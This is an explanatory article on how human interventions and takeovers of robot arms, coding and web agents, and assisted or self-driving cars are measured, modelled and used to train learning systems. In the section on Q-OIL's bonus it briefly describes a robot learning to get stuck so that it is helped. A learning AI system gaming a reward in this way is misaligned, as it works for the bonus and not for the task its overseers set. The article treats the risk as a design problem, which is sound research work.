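A noisily rational human responds only to the value of her options. If a robot arm reaches for a glass twice, from the same position and in the same way, she is equally likely to stop it both times, even if the second reach follows ten seconds of fumbling. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked assumptions like this against how people behave.

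### Takeovers after stalled progress

Eight people experienced in controlling robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks: lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. The arm was learning with HIL-SERL, and the participants could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

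The researchers also trained an expert program for each task and used its value estimates to score the runs. V* is the value of a situation if the expert acts from then on, and Q* is the value of taking one particular action first. The tasks reward only success, and later success counts for less, so a high V* means roughly that the arm is close to finishing.

People tended to take over after the robot's progress, measured as the change in V* over the preceding steps, had stalled or reversed. This held for every participant and task. They do not seem to have been reacting to bad actions, because the robot's actions when they took over scored about the same, relative to the expert's, as its actions at other times.

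The programmed supervisors in the RLIF experiments instead intervened when a single action fell too far below their own standard. The finding also suggests that penalizing the last action before a takeover targets the wrong action, although RLIF's algorithm does pass some of the penalty back to earlier steps.

Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the briefing used similar words, the result may partly reflect the instructions.

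The result also doesn't rule out every noisily rational model. A supervisor can't see what the arm plans to do, so she has to predict it, and an arm that has been stuck for ten seconds will probably stay stuck. Her estimate of the value of letting it continue can therefore fall even though the situation hasn't changed. A robot could allow for this by modelling what she expects, as MILE does, if the model also included what she has seen so far.

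The participants could also help the arm, which someone with only an off switch can't do. Switching off an arm that is already stuck gains her little, so she may do it less often than she would take control if she could.

### A model with a memory

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a progress-aware model of when people intervene. At step t, the chance that a person is intervening is

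- p₁ if V*(now) − V*(k steps ago) < δ
- p₂ otherwise

where k is how far back the model looks and δ is the least progress that counts as getting somewhere. Suppose k is 10, δ is 0.05 and two arms are both in a situation worth 0.60. Ten steps ago, one was at 0.40 and the other at 0.59. The first has gained 0.20, so its supervisor intervenes with probability p₂. The second has gained 0.01, so its supervisor intervenes with the higher probability p₁. A model that sees only the current situation and action must give both arms the same probability.

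The researchers chose one k and one δ for all tasks and participants, then tested the model on human data they had held back.

| Model of the supervisor | Share of its predicted interventions that happened | Share of actual interventions it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes at random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Reacts to a poor action | 11% | 45% |
| Reacts to stalled progress | 18% | 61% |

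The progress-aware model did best, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. The figures imply that people intervened on about 18% of the steps it flagged and 5% of the steps it didn't. People are much more likely to intervene when progress stalls, but even then they usually don't.

The model was better at predicting which learning algorithms would work. Four people supervised six algorithms on two of the tasks. When simulated supervisors built on the progress-aware model took their place, the six algorithms ranked in the same order by final success. A random ordering would match one time in 720. Designers can therefore use such a model to compare algorithms, even though a robot applying it would learn little from any single stop.

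### Corrections that only sometimes help

The participants often steered badly after taking over. By the expert's estimates, their actions would have taken on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach success as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for recorded demonstrations. In about 83% of the stretches under human control, participants made slower progress than the expert would have, and in 30% they moved further from success.

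The human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The noisily rational formula gives these percentages when β times the difference in value is between 0.07 and 0.84. In the wine-glass example, that product was 2 for someone who wanted the glass cleared. The formula can therefore fit these results only if β is low or the choices barely differ in value.

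Some of these apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. The participants' actions also tended to score below those of the policy the robot eventually learned, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues think people were often pursuing a different solution, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grip it from the right. The expert's estimates assume that the expert will complete the task, so they undervalue the first step of a different plan. A robot that treated the difference as random error would miss a consistent preference for gripping from the left.

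These percentages describe how people steered, not how often they were right to take over. A person can correctly see that an arm is stuck and then move it clumsily, as RLIF assumes.

### A bonus for human control

The study's learning algorithm, also called Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for each step under human control. It uses the person's movements to suggest where the robot should explore, and copies them only lightly. The bonus has less effect as the robot improves and people intervene less.

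A bonus could teach the robot to get stuck in order to be helped. If the bonus is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an ordinary learner would add 0.099 to the value of the action that led to the takeover, and a little less to the action before that. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value estimates. The first learns only from the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the first, so the bonus never raises the value of the actions before a takeover.

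With four people supervising two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did better than every competing method. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. On three tasks with a real arm and one operator, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the competing methods, and it needed nearly 30% less human effort.

The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained model controlling two robot arms. The comparison method copied corrections and learned from the task reward, but gave no bonus.

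| Task | Success without the bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Human control without the bonus | Human control with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| Pour coffee beans into a beaker | 30% | 70% | 24% | 11% |

The coffee figures come from only ten trials, but the bonus seems to have helped a robot that already copied people's corrections. RLIF lowers the value of what the robot did before the person took over, while Q-OIL raises the value of what the person did afterwards. If the person switches the robot off instead of taking over, Q-OIL has no human actions to reward.

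### Interrupting a coding agent

People who use agents for their own work decide for themselves when to step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users interrupted Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

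Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, much as a deferring robot would. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. According to Anthropic, beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks.

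A learner that counted every uninterrupted turn as approval would infer that the agent serves beginners better, because they interrupt less often. Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell over time, from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

The table lists the most common reasons for interrupting, from a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The last column gives a rough judgement of whether each reason counts against the agent's work.

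| Reason for the interruption | Share | Does it count against the agent's work? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Often, though the request may have been incomplete |
| The agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much | 17% | Partly |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | No |
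| The user changed the requirements | 5% | Not by the original request |

The second reason resembles the stalled progress in the robot study, although it also covers impatience. The last three make up 19% of interruptions, so a learner that took every stop as evidence against the agent's latest action would be wrong at least that often. The share could be larger, because the listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions. Claude assigned the reasons by analysing the sessions, so they aren't the users' own explanations.

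### Taking over from a web agent

Users' own explanations are available for a much smaller group. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, and the participants chose the rest.

People took over to correct mistakes, to break the agent out of a loop, or to deal with menus and security checks that it couldn't handle. Some stopped it in advance because it had made an error on an earlier attempt. Others stepped in after discovering a preference while watching. Someone who had asked for toothpaste might not realize that the brand mattered until the agent picked the wrong one. The off-switch game treats a stop as good evidence about something the request left out. That is true of this last kind of stop, but a takeover at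 a security check shows only that the agent needed help.

The participants fell into four groups:

- Some seldom intervened, but kept control once they had it.
- Some intervened often and passed control back and forth.
- Some stepped in briefly, fairly early, and handed control back.
- Some hardly ever intervened. Guo and colleagues left this group out of their prediction tests because its data contained no interventions.

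Some people hardly ever intervene. An agent that expected them to step in as often as the most active users do would mistake their silence for strong approval.

Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict interventions from the task so far, the current page and the agent's proposed action. The best model predicted 85.3% of steps correctly, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention. Unlike that rule, it identified some interventions, but its F1 score for doing so was 0.30 (1 is perfect), only slightly above the 0.26 from predicting an intervention at every step. The test contained only 251 steps, and newer models might do better.

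They also built an agent that asks for help when the model predicts an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the original agent. So even weak predictions may help an agent decide when to ask, which is easier than working out what a person wants.

### Drivers who take back the wheel

Driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision produce many more takeovers. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers and kept 6,206 for their main analysis. In the other 62%, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at something like a red light, or the reviewers couldn't tell what was happening. When a driver takes the wheel to turn into her own street, the takeover isn't evidence that the car was keeping its lane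 badly.

The remaining takeovers show that drivers do respond to how the car behaves. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving during the assisted period before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the real car closed on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining gap, than the simulated driver did. This fits MILE's assumption that people compare the machine's action with what they would do themselves. It is also consistent with the noisily rational model, since closing in too fast lowers the value of letting the car continue.

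Timing is a problem even in these detailed records. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, so a learner using the switch-off time would place the intervention too late. The danger also often grew briefly after the switch-off. Among 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead, 78.5% came nearer to a collision in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the car was closest to a collision about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average. A learner that judged the takeover by the next second might conclude that the driver had made things worse.

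### What counts as a disengagement

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each "disengagement", or switch out of autonomous mode. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch-off after the technology failed, or one that the test driver had to make for safety. Only the second kind involves human judgement, because in the first the machine stops itself.

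*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) found that test drivers started more than 80% of reported disengagements, because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or because they didn't trust the car enough to wait. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* notes that companies typically tell safety drivers to disengage if they have any doubts, and that what counts as a doubt varies between drivers and companies.

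Companies then decided which of these stops to report. The regulator intended the definition to spare them from reporting "each common or routine disengagement", as quoted in WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's 2026 rules, describes the old requirement as covering any switch-off, including precautionary and routine ones. Since the regulator has described the rule in both ways, companies probably didn't all apply it the same way.

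The written explanations don't add much. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) reports only 312 different descriptions among the 6,584 reports for 2023, because each company generally filled in its own templates. A learner could get the company's category for a stop from such a record, but little about what the driver saw.

Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, points out that the self-driving company Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The software may have got worse, the cars may have driven on harder roads, or the drivers may have become more cautious.

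California has now dropped these reports, saying they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Under the new rules, companies report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. They also report other events, such as hard braking. The change is sensible for a safety regulator, but it removes the records most useful for learning what people prefer, those in which the car was working as designed and the driver still didn't like what it did.

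### The same count from different supervisors

A count of interventions can't separate a machine's quality from its supervisor's habits. These made-up cases all produce five stops per 100 actions.

| Situation | Share of actions that are bad | Chance that she stops a bad one | Chance that she stops a good one | Bad actions nobody stops, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, attentive supervisor | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
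| Poor machine, trusting or distracted supervisor | 25% | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Faultless machine, nervous supervisor | 0% | any | 5% | 0 |

To tell the three cases apart, someone has to check a sample of the actions that nobody stopped. More data of the same kind won't help, because the cases would still match after a million actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly notes that fewer interventions don't show improvement if failures increase. It recommends recording what triggered each takeover, what the machine proposed, what it then did and how the task ended.

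The reason for a stop is harder to recover later. According to *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), a major collection of recordings from ordinary driving lacks the drivers' own reasons for taking over, so researchers can only sort takeovers into rough groups. Asking people at the time would help, as the "undo" command did for the safety driver in the experiment by Kendall and colleagues, but it takes effort, and people may not know exactly what startled them.

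### Training on real interruptions

Anthropic's study does not describe any training on users' interruptions. The company writes that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and that Claude Code asks them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The nearest documented case comes from self-driving cars. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,843 disengagements from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou for *DRARL*, a project involving Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company Didi. They rebuilt representative cases in a simulator and trained a driving policy on them. This is a research experiment, and the paper doesn't present it as how Didi trains the cars it operates.

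Their method is meant to identify why the driver stopped the car. A prediction program, trained on the driving policy's past experience, estimates where each nearby road user is likely to go. The method then searches back from the takeover for movements that were very unlikely according to those estimates, such as a cyclist rushing across a junction. If it finds one, it treats that movement as the cause and trains the policy on variations of the scene. Otherwise, it labels the stop "casual" and discards it.

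The cause of a stop often comes several seconds before it, and some stops have nothing to do with the car's driving. The method deals with both problems, but its filter recognises only one kind of cause, unusual behaviour by another road user. If a driver takes over because the car corners too sharply on an empty road, the method would discard her stop as casual, even though she was objecting to the car's driving.
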